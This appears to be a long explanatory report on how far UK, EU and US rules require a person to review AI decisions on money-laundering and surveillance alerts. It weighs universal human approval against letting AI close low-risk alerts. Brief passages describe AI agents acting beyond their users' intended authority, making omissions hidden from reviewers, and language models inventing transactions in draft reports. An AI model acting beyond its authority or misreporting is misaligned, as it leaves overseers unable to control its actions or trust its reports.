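The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a firm's nominated officer to consider each internal report and determine whether it gives grounds for suspicion. An AI could prepare that judgment, but the officer must make it. This duty begins only when an internal report reaches the officer, so it does not prevent software from closing alerts earlier.

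The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has explained in draft which decisions it considers significant. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud, which can count as significant because of its effect on the person's finances. Some decisions seriously affect only some customers. A one-day hold on a payment, for example, is trivial for most people but not for someone whose rent is due. If a firm cannot tell which customers a type of decision will seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to all of them.

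The draft also distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that applies a simple rule a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Only the first makes its own decision. A fixed rule that holds every payment to a listed country might therefore fall outside the provisions, but an AI that assesses which customers look suspicious would be covered.

The ICO's approach to scores differs from the SCHUFA judgment. In the insurance example in the ICO's *What is ADM?*, the risk score is profiling, and the automated decision comes when the insurer bases a premium on that score. UK courts may consider SCHUFA but need not follow it, because the EU court decided it after Brexit.

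### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Both the EU and UK rules depend on whether a person's role in a decision is meaningful. Article 76 does not define "meaningful", and the most detailed account is in the ICO's draft. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the authority and discretion to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision.

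An analyst who opens the hardware shop's deposits, checks the insurance policy and has the authority to overrule the AI would meet all of these requirements. Even a senior analyst probably would not meet them if they saw only the AI's summary and an "approve" button.

Under the ICO draft, human involvement counts only if it comes before the firm applies the decision to the customer, while the decision can still be changed. Designing the system does not count, and neither do spot checks, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. In effect, a firm falls outside the UK's automated-decision rules only if a person approves each decision beforehand. If people review decisions only afterwards, even every one, the rules still apply and the firm must provide the safeguards. The UK generally permits automation with safeguards, so a bank can choose either route.

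In the draft's workplace example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. The same reasoning applies directly to staff surveillance. If a monitoring tool flags a trader's chat message, a manager who reads the whole conversation before deciding is meaningfully involved, but one who sends a warning for every flag is not.

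Human review can also lose its legal significance if the reviewer agrees with the AI out of habit. In 2019 the ICO wanted firms to monitor for reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the decisions they reviewed might count as solely automated. Reviewers also had to be confident that the firm would not penalise them for overriding the system. The agreement rate alone does little to show whether a reviewer assessed the outputs, because a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate system 98% of the time. The firm needs other evidence of the assessment, and the 2026 draft tells it to keep a record of how the person was involved.

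Firms often misjudge whether human involvement is meaningful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the ICO examined recruitment tools, many employers described them as decision support, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently. Neither finding concerns banks, but a compliance team with a backlog has the same incentive to treat a signature as a review.

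Agents make the question harder because they take many small decisions before a large one. In October 2026 the ICO called for evidence on agents and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that firms must assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. For example, an agent might choose which records to open, leave out the shop's card sales, rate the deposits as suspicious and draft a recommendation to close the account. An analyst who reviews only that recommendation cannot see the omission it depends on. The ICO also expects firms to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

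The regulator took a similar position on advertising in November. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, it wants oversight to involve more than reviewing a campaign's results afterwards, and it does not accept that some human involvement always exempts a decision from the rules.

Very little of this is binding yet. The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, and consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow that summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed it as forthcoming. Separate guidance on agents is due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026).

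A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account. Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### Monitoring of staff and trades

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Monitoring customers for money laundering is not one of them. Assessing people's creditworthiness is, with an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. Banks sometimes cite that exception for their money-laundering systems, but they don't need it, because a system that looks for structuring does not assess creditworthiness.

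A bank's surveillance of its employees could be high-risk under the Act while its surveillance of customers is not. The Act lists AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, which plausibly covers software that searches employees' chats for signs of misconduct. It exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles individuals. A tool that builds a risk score for each trader profiles individuals, even if its vendor argues that it evaluates only messages.

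Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

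None of this requires a person to approve every alert in advance. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, and the degree of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Its drafters set no similar requirement for staff monitoring.

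These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for listed uses, including staff monitoring, to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since February 2025, firms have been banned from using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and human review does not make a banned use lawful. Software that analyses traders' voices for stress during calls would break this rule. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the ban because text is not biometric data.

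Trade surveillance has an older and more direct requirement. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957, which supplements the EU's market-abuse law, requires firms that arrange or execute trades to ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" in detecting suspicious orders and transactions. It does not define "appropriate", so a firm might let AI dismiss the weakest alerts and have people analyse the rest. But a firm whose AI closed every trade alert would struggle to show any human analysis. EU anti-money-laundering law has no equivalent provision about alerts.

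### The United States

In April 2026, three US bank supervisors replaced their longstanding guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. They also replaced a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for banks to test their models, generally validate them before first use, monitor their results and have independent experts challenge them. It does not require a person to review each output.

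The guidance covers only part of alert handling. It applies to a statistical score that ranks alerts, such as the one that puts the hardware shop's alert 480th, which is a model. A fixed rule, such as the filter that catches the shop's deposits, is too simple to count as one. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, so it does not cover the agent that reads the score and recommends closing the alert. A bank must determine suitable controls for such agents through its own risk management.

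Even within its scope, SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An agent that wrongly closed thousands of alerts could cause a bank to violate the reporting rules, whether or not the guidance covered the agent.

FinCEN's proposal of April 2026 would encourage banks to use AI. When considering enforcement against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses innovative tools "such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its programme. Buying AI would not be enough, since the tool must show that the programme works. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions no duty to have a person review alerts. FinCEN also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles to money-laundering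 programmes.

The same proposal would generally limit enforcement against a bank with a properly designed programme to significant or systemic failures. One analyst's mistaken closure of an alert would hardly qualify, but an AI that makes the same mistake on every similar alert might. Automation could therefore increase a bank's exposure to enforcement even under a rule that favours it.

The proposal does require a person in one respect, since each institution would need a compliance officer in the United States who is responsible for day-to-day compliance. Staff abroad could perform some functions, but existing rules generally prevent a bank from sharing suspicious activity reports with them. A bank that planned to have an overseas team check AI-drafted reports would need to resolve this restriction first. The proposed requirements will not take effect unless FinCEN adopts a final rule.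 Of the US texts, the OCC's 2019 letter still deals most directly with software that takes action.

Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Its December 2025 oversight report discussed AI agents for the first time. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, lists risks including agents acting without human validation or beyond the authority their user intended. FINRA encourages firms to determine where they need a person in the loop, but does not specify which actions require one.

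The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules apply regardless of the technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a registered principal (a manager licensed to supervise) to review securities transactions and business correspondence. Firms may focus this review on riskier items. AI can help select those items, but it cannot be the registered principal.

### The rules compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

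| Rule | Action covered | Human review, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment (EU) | Decisions with significant effects on a person, such as closing an account | Before the decision, unless an exception allows automation | Binding |
| Delegated Regulation 2016/957 (EU) | Detecting suspicious orders and trades | "An appropriate level of human analysis"; no set time | Binding |
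| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Decisions with significant effects on a person | Afterwards, on request; beforehand for some kinds of data and one legal basis | Binding since 5 February 2026 |
| Money Laundering Regulations 2017 (UK) | Internal reports of suspicion | Nominated officer considers each before deciding whether there are grounds for suspicion | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 (US) | Brokers' transactions and correspondence | Registered principal reviews, with a focus on risk | Binding on FINRA members |
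| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) (EU) | Accepting or refusing customers, occasional transactions, changes to due diligence; not closing an alert as such | "Meaningful human intervention", probably beforehand | Binding from 10 July 2027 |
| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 69 (EU) | Reports of suspicion | Compliance officer transmits them; no express duty to read each | Binding from 10 July 2027 |
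| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk systems, probably including staff monitoring | A person must be able to override or stop the system during use | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Statistical models and non-generative AI; not agents | Expert challenge and validation of the model, not of each alert | Guidance, not enforceable |
| OCC letter of 2019 (US) | Automatic filing of some structuring reports | An investigator first for certain alerts; a sample of the rest afterwards | Opinion on one bank's plan |
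| FINRA oversight report (US) | Use of AI agents by brokers | Firm determines where it needs a person | Guidance |
| ICO guidance on automated decisions (UK) | What counts as meaningful involvement | A person assesses each decision before the firm applies it | Draft |
| FinCEN programme rule (US) | Money-laundering programmes as a whole | A US-based officer oversees compliance; no review of each alert | Proposal |

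## The case for a person approving every action

The law leaves closing most alerts to the bank's judgment, but many vendors and advisers recommend a stricter limit. In their view, AI may flag alerts, gather evidence, draft reports and recommend outcomes, but a person should decide how to resolve every alert, including whether to close one that looks harmless.

### Who holds this view

CSI's *Finding the Right Balance* makes the most direct case for human approval. Jessica Tirado, who manages the anti-money-laundering software that CSI sells to banks, wrote the article for community banks. She would let AI group related alerts, mark duplicates and label an alert "likely benign", but would require a human investigator to sign off on each decision to clear or escalate. She also wants people to finalise every suspicious activity report and confirm any account freeze or closure. The Virginia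 Association of Community Banks published a shorter version of the same argument for its members, *Balancing AI‑Driven AML With Human Control* (2025).

Supporters disagree about whether the rule should be permanent. Napier AI, another vendor, says human review is the only viable model and "not an interim compromise". Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, leaves the decision to file with compliance staff "for now, at least". CUNA Strategic Services' *From Automation to Intelligence* says most organisations begin with human approval and many later automate low-risk decisions. AI developers also promise human approval. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* says users approve the work of its Claude model before anyone files it or acts on it, even when the agent runs by itself every night.

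The popularity of this view is weak evidence that it is right. If the bank makes every final decision, the vendor is less likely to get the blame for a bad one, and CSI points out that regulators fine banks, not vendors. Banks also have a reason to sound cautious. According to Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers*, many banks expect regulators to distrust any claim that AI can replace staff without harming results, so they often say that AI will only help investigators work better.

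### The arguments

If a closed alert later turns out to involve laundering, an examiner will ask who closed it and why. CSI argues that a bank has no defensible answer if its AI closed the alert. A log could record the AI's reasons, but a supervisor cannot question or discipline a log. Accountability does not always require a person to approve each case. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer of US Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations, not for a decision on a particular alert. A bank could likewise hold one executive responsible for every alert its AI closes. But that executive would know nothing about the hardware shop's deposits and could not explain why the bank accepted them.

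Some actions are also hard to undo. A bank can correct a suspicious activity report, but investigators may already have read the first version. Software can repeat a mistake quickly, too. CSI warns that one wrongly weighted variable could freeze legitimate accounts across a bank before anyone notices. If a person had to approve each freeze, the error would spread only as fast as staff could work, and one of them might spot the pattern.

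Although a bank can reopen a closed alert, it may never learn that it should, because a launderer will not complain as a customer with a frozen account would. The analyst who approves the closure may be the last person to look at the case.

Unusual cases may need context that the AI lacks. In CSI's example, a model trained mostly on cash structuring might miss a scheme that quickly turns cryptocurrency into cash, whereas a person could recognise it from its similarity to older schemes. An analyst might also know that a storm had knocked out card terminals in the shop owner's town, so everyone was paying in cash.

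AI can also supply context. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. Analysts who used it said its written explanations pointed them to non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor. This supports letting AI gather evidence for a person to weigh, provided that the person can see the evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes attaching cited evidence to each recommendation, along with the missing facts that would change it. For the shop, the AI might recommend closing the alert because of the insurance policy, but escalating it if the policy has lapsed, so the analyst would know to check whether the policy is still in force.

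Finally, a customer or employee needs a person who can change the outcome. If software flags a trader's joke as misconduct, the trader can at least explain it to a manager. The shop owner can't explain herself if the bank reports her, because the bank must not tell her about the report, so someone at the bank has to consider her side before it files.

Banks have little incentive to limit how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, writes that no institution has faced serious consequences for filing too many, and expects AI agents to increase the number of reports without necessarily improving them. A person with authority to refuse a filing is one of the few restraints on excessive filing, though that person has the same incentive to file.

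These arguments are strongest for reports, freezes and account closures, which can harm someone directly. For routine alerts, the benefit of approval depends on whether reviewers notice what the AI has missed.

### Co-Investigator AI

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this division of labour. The system drafts the narrative of a suspicious activity report, which explains who did what, when, where and how, and an investigator then revises the draft. The paper cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes.

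The team first gave raw case data to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well. But when a case involved several people, overlapping crimes and a long transaction history, the models invented transactions and conversations, despite instructions not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time the models had saved.

Co-Investigator AI therefore divides the task among smaller components. Software turns the alert's transactions and customer records into a structured summary, and a privacy filter masks sensitive details before any outside language model receives them. Statistical models rank the types of crime the case might involve. A planning agent uses this ranking to choose among seven specialist agents, which look for signs such as sudden bursts of payments, links to high-risk countries and suspicious wording in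 messages. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists. A writing agent then combines the findings into a draft, with the masked details restored, and a checking agent compares the amounts, dates and identities with the original data.

The investigator sees any mismatches and edits the draft, and the system uses those edits to improve later drafts. Naik and colleagues intend each draft as a starting point for the investigator's own work and explicitly reject an "approve-and-go" design.

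Before releasing the system, the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the system's drafts against narratives that investigators had written. The team describes the scores as consistently high but gives no figures. Six experienced investigators at a global financial-technology company then rated drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. Ratings of the specialist components ranged from 3.50 for analysing financial transactions to 5.00 for detecting unusual locations.

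Each published percentage is the average rating divided by five, which makes the results look better than they are. A rating of 3.06 is close to the middle of the scale but became 61%, and even the lowest possible rating would have become 20%. The conclusion then presents the 61% as a time saving, although the investigators rated potential savings and the evaluation includes no timings. The 100% for detecting unusual locations means only that every rating was a 5, not that the component made no errors.

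The evaluation had no comparison group writing reports without the system. Naik and colleagues do not state how many drafts the investigators rated or count the invented facts and omissions in them. They also did not plant errors to see whether investigators would catch them, so the results cannot show that human revision makes the reports accurate. The results also provide no evidence about alerts that an AI recommends closing, which far outnumber reports.

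### What universal approval costs

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each. The reviews take about 3,333 hours, so the bank needs 24 reviewers if each has 140 hours a month for alerts. If 90% of the alerts are false, the time of about 21 of those reviewers goes to checking legitimate activity. At the 30 to 45 minutes per alert that Sanction Scanner reports, the bank would need 36 to 54 reviewers.

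AI can reduce this by gathering the evidence before a reviewer opens the alert. If each alert then took eight minutes, ten reviewers would be enough. Cutting that to two minutes would reduce the number to three, but they would barely have time to read the AI's summary, let alone check the transactions behind it.

Faster drafting can also give people more decisions to make. According to Butler, a small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens with AI. If a person had to approve every action, someone would still have to decide each case.

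### US Bank's alert caps

The main objection to having a person approve every action is that a firm short of reviewers may respond by flagging less. In an account published by Swift, the bank-messaging network, compliance teams were under pressure to keep costs down, and attempts to save money by monitoring less led to censure from regulators.

The best-documented example is US Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the Department of Justice's statement of facts as part of a 2018 settlement. From 2004, the bank's software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. Managers set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, although they could have reviewed everything above a given level of risk. They cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also ran 22 rules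 that searched for particular patterns, and it capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

Another setting stopped the rules from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), this applied however suspicious the new activity was. If the hardware shop had banked there and an analyst had accepted the owner's first explanation, the owner could have structured deposits for three months without triggering another alert from those rules.

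Staff knew the caps caused the bank to miss crime because they investigated samples of alerts from just below the cut-off. In November 2011 the employee in charge of this testing reported that, for the four rules tested, 30% to 80% of the sampled alerts had led to a suspicious activity report over the past year. Ordinary alerts lead to a report far less often, if industry figures for false positives are roughly right. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the testing instead, and the employee recorded a false reason for the decision in the minutes.

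The bank later re-examined six months of transactions with the caps removed and some other gaps in its monitoring closed. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 late reports and more than $318 million of suspicious activity to suppressed alerts alone. U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, and prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. FinCEN required the bank to pay another $70 million.

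The bank could have afforded the staff to review the extra alerts as they arose. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would have occupied about ten people, with more time needed to investigate and write the reports.

The US Bank case partly supports the objection. Having people decide each alert did little good when managers had already limited how many alerts the reviewers would see. But the case doesn't show that AI would have done better if it had been allowed to close alerts. Many of the alerts below the cut-off were reportable, so a system that treated them as low-risk would have repeated the bank's mistake.

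The case also shows that a person can fail to use the context that human approval is supposed to bring. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals by the brother of Scott Tucker, a customer who was running an illegal lending scheme through the bank. An analyst asked the branch to explain the withdrawals, but an employee there was reluctant to contact such a valuable client. With the 30-day filing deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without a report or an explanation.

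### More reviewers or better alerts

Supporters of universal approval reply that a firm in US Bank's position should hire more people or improve its detection, but should not remove the person who decides. The authorities also blamed the bank's staffing. FinCEN's director at the time, Kenneth Blanco, said the bank had capped alerts rather than "increase capacity". By the 2018 settlement, the bank had increased its capacity. It had replaced its software and spent more than $200 million on improvements, and it employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

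Hiring may be harder for other firms. US Bank itself had paid investigators below-market salaries and lost some to competitors. Moody's also notes that managers and shareholders may expect AI to reduce headcount, and advises compliance officers to lower those expectations early. A bank that buys AI to save on salaries is unlikely to hire more reviewers.

Better detection can reduce the work. One firm in AFME's survey cut its alerts by 60% after AI made its surveillance more accurate. With the same reduction, the bank in the earlier calculation would have 4,000 alerts a month and need ten reviewers instead of 24. But at other firms in the survey, false positives and transcription errors created more manual work.

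An improved system may also raise more alerts because it finds crime that the old rules missed. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and a larger share of them proved useful. At 20 minutes each, 302 alerts take about 101 hours, which is less than one reviewer's month. One reviewer can easily approve every action at that volume, so the workload objection matters mainly to firms with thousands of alerts.

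However, better detection can weaken the human-approval rule it is supposed to protect, because nobody approves each decision not to raise an alert. CSI opposes closing alerts automatically but lists suppressing benign alerts among AI's benefits. A firm that wants a person to decide the outcome of every alert therefore also needs people to test samples from below the alert threshold, as US Bank did until 2012, and enough investigators to act on the results.

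## The case for letting AI close low-risk alerts

Most alerts are false alarms, so supporters of a looser limit would let AI close the alerts least likely to matter and record its reasons. People would then review the cases where their judgment is most useful.

### Who would allow it

Some vendors already sell this option. Customers can set Sigma360's agent for screening alerts either to recommend a decision or to close the alert itself. Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025) reports the company's claim that the agent cuts manual reviews by up to 90%. In Britain, Starling Bank has deployed an agent that investigates a money-laundering alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*.

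Banking Today's *Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, wants their automation to go beyond fetching data for analysts. It also describes a bank whose long-term goal is to clear low-risk alerts without manual work.

The consultancy McKinsey's position is less clear. Its *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents that handle investigations "from alert to case closure" with human oversight, but in the firm's October 2026 report, people make the final decisions.

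The main argument is that reviewers' attention is limited. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, lists giving government agencies "highly useful information" among the aims of monitoring. Rereading thousands of harmless alerts does little to serve that aim. People also don't always close alerts carefully. Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering*, a law firm's summary of a Hong Kong supervisory review, reports that banks closed some alerts without sufficient justification. A bank can make an AI record a reason for every alert it closes, although the reason may still be wrong.

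The trade-surveillance agent from Hsu and colleagues closes low-scoring alerts but escalates those involving restricted securities or unknown patterns. That could be the limit on which alerts AI may close. Suppose an alert flags a fund manager who bought a retailer's shares the day before its results. She buys a similar amount every week to track an index, so the agent closes the alert and records that explanation. But if her firm were secretly advising the retailer on a takeover, the shares would be on its restricted list, and the alert would go to a person even if the purchase looked routine.

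Restricted securities are an exception because the firm may hold inside information, so a miss could harm the firm far more than usual. Unknown patterns are an exception because the model has seen no similar cases, so a low score is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows which alerts a person should review. Let p be the chance that an alert is reportable, L the cost of missing a reportable case, m the share of reportable cases that a reviewer misses, and c the cost of one review. If the AI closes the alert, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews it, the bank pays c and still loses pmL on average, because reviewers miss some cases. Review is therefore worth its cost when c + pmL is less than pL, or:

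p(1 − m)L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $40, a missed case costs $50,000 and reviewers miss 20% of reportable cases. Review then saves more than it costs when the chance that an alert is reportable is above 40 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.1%. A person should review alerts above that cut-off, and the AI may close the rest. The calculation leaves out the harm a reviewer does by reporting an innocent customer, which would raise the cut-off slightly.

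A cut-off of fewer than 1 reportable alert in 1,000 is demanding. If between 5% and 10% of alerts lead to a report, as industry figures suggest, the average alert is 50 to 100 times more likely to be reportable than the cut-off allows. The AI must therefore be able to pick out a group of alerts that is far safer than the rest. The hardware shop's alert might belong to such a group if the insurance policy is genuine and the owner's cash takings rise and fall with her card sales, but the bank would need evidence that alerts like hers meet the cut-off.

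If the AI can do this, the savings are large. If 6,000 of the bank's 10,000 monthly alerts fall below the cut-off, with an average 0.03% chance of being reportable, closing them automatically saves $240,000 a month, or the time of about 14 reviewers. The AI would close about 1.8 reportable cases a month. Reviewers would have caught 1.4 of those, so the extra misses cost about $72,000, leaving the bank a net saving of $168,000 a month.

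The same formula can also favour human review. FIS, a banking-technology company, sells an agent that gathers evidence and recommends an outcome but cannot close a case until an analyst confirms the recommendation. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design the agent, expects it to cut first-review time by more than 90%. If this projection proved right and costs fell in proportion, a $40 review would cost $4 and the cut-off would drop to 0.01%. Many alerts that don't justify a $40 review would then be worth a person's time, provided that reviewers working so quickly still caught 80% of reportable cases.

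Poor reviewers have the opposite effect. If reviewers missed 80% of reportable cases instead of 20%, the cut-off would rise to 0.4%, and the bank could justify closing more alerts automatically, though it would be better off finding out why its reviewers were missing so many cases.

A bank should base the cut-off on the cost of hiring another reviewer, even when it is short of staff. It might argue that a review costs as much as the reviewer's time would be worth if spent on a more serious alert. On the figures above, reading an alert with a 5% chance of being reportable is worth $2,000, so a bank that used that as the cost of a review would close everything below 5%. That may be a sensible way to ration reviewers' time on one bad day, but as a policy it would excuse the kind of understaffing behind US Bank's alert caps.

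### Scores must match real frequencies

The rule works only if p matches how often alerts turn out to be reportable, so that about one in 1,000 alerts scored at 0.1% is reportable. Many scores are useful only for ranking. *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) describes a bank that rates each customer's risk from 0 to 1, but a rating of 0.2 does not necessarily mean a 20% chance of crime.

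A model can rank alerts in the right order and still give the wrong probability that each one is reportable. If the true chances were ten times the scores, the bank would be closing alerts with a 1% chance of being reportable while believing the chance was 0.1%. Developers can cause the opposite error by training a model on data with an unusually high share of crime, which tends to make its raw scores too high. An agent's statement that it is "highly confident" can't be treated as a probability until someone checks how often such statements are right.

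To test the scores, the bank can sort past alerts into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share that people found reportable. The lowest bands need many alerts, because a band of 500 would probably contain no reportable case whether its true rate was 0.1% or 0.05%.

Automatic closure also removes data needed for this test. The Hong Kong bank in Banking Today trained its model on a year of alerts and the outcomes of their reviews. Once a model closes low-scoring alerts by itself, those alerts have no human review outcomes. If the bank leaves them out of the next round of training, the model learns nothing new about them. The bank could instead count them as harmless, but then the model is trained to repeat any wrong closures. For example, if the shop owner really is banking a drug dealer's takings and the AI accepts her insurance policy as the explanation, her alert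 becomes a training example in which such a policy explains the deposits.

A bank sometimes learns of the AI's mistakes from outside, for instance when police ask about a customer whose alert it closed. But those cases mostly involve crimes the police already know about. To find the other mistakes, the bank needs people to review some of the closed alerts.

### Sampling what the AI has closed

The bank should put a random sample of the alerts the AI closed into the ordinary review queue. Reviewers should see the original records but not the AI's score, its reasons or its decision to close the alert. Otherwise they may just agree with the AI, and the bank would be measuring their trust in it instead of its accuracy.

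If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen closures and find no missed case, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 0.1%. This is because, if 0.1% of closures were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. When reviewers find no missed cases, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of closures examined. A single missed case in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the bank would then need to expand the sample to about 4,750 in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 0.1%.

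This assumes that reviewers find every missed case in the sample. If they overlook 20%, as in the earlier example, finding none in 3,000 closures supports an upper limit of 0.125%, and the bank needs to review 3,750 closures to lower it to 0.1%.

Reviewing a sample of 3,000 alerts at $40 each costs $120,000. The bank that closes 6,000 alerts a month could spread the reviews over three months and still keep most of its savings. A bank that closes 500 a month would have to review every alert for six months, so it would save nothing during that time. If a vendor updated the model before the sample was complete, the bank might have to start again.

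If half the closures have almost no chance of being reportable, a low overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate among alerts that scored just below the cut-off. The bank should therefore sample those alerts more heavily, and weight the results when it estimates the overall rate.

The sampling needs to be continuous. Banking Today explains that the HKMA expects banks to review their monitoring systems, including any mechanism for "discounting" alerts, every year, or sooner if something prompts it. A bank that closes 6,000 alerts a month would close 72,000 between annual reviews.

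### What banks have reported

In 2025 and 2026, banks and their advisers published encouraging figures on workload and detection. But none of the results described here includes the share of automatic closures that were wrong, which the rule depends on.

The largest improvement was at a global bank, one of four with case studies in HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). The bank replaced fixed rules with AI that scores risk from transactions and customer records, and now monitors more than a billion transactions a month. False positives fell by up to 60%, detection of suspicious activity rose two- to fourfold, and investigations became about 50% faster. Rowena, who reports these figures, describes no comparison group and does not say whether the bank or the HKMA measured them. Because the scores went to analysts for review, the case supports using AI to raise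 better alerts but has little bearing on whether AI should close them.

The experience of another of the four banks is a reason for caution about low scores. The bank had trouble with money mules and shell companies among its business customers, so it built a new model to rate those customers' risk. The new model gave a high rating to many customers whom the old one had rated only medium. The bank escalated 70% of that group for investigation and eventually ended its relationship with 40% over financial-crime concerns. If it had let an AI close alerts based on the old ratings, it would probably have missed some of these customers.

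The Hong Kong bank that hopes to clear alerts automatically has not reported doing so. It tested its model for six months, refined it with user feedback and then used its scores to prioritize alerts. Banking Today gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

McKinsey's October 2026 report gives figures from live investigations, but people still made the decisions. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports that banks reduced human processing time by more than 40%, and that the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when McKinsey compared them with set checklists. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so it has an interest in the results.

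The report also includes less favourable findings. The AI's results agreed between 72% and 100% of the time when it processed the same input more than once, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese account of the report. It did better on questions that data could settle, and worse on judgments such as whether a customer's behaviour was reasonable. Deciding whether to accept the shop owner's explanation is that kind of judgment. CafeF adds that the results come mainly from McKinsey's work with European banks in 2025 and 2026.

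Starling's agent comes closest to what supporters want, but the bank has not published its alert volumes, its false-positive rates or how much people review the agent's decisions. Better evidence may take time because, although most Hong Kong banks use AI somewhere in risk or compliance, Rowena reports that very few use autonomous agents in their core detection systems.

### A prototype for digital collectibles

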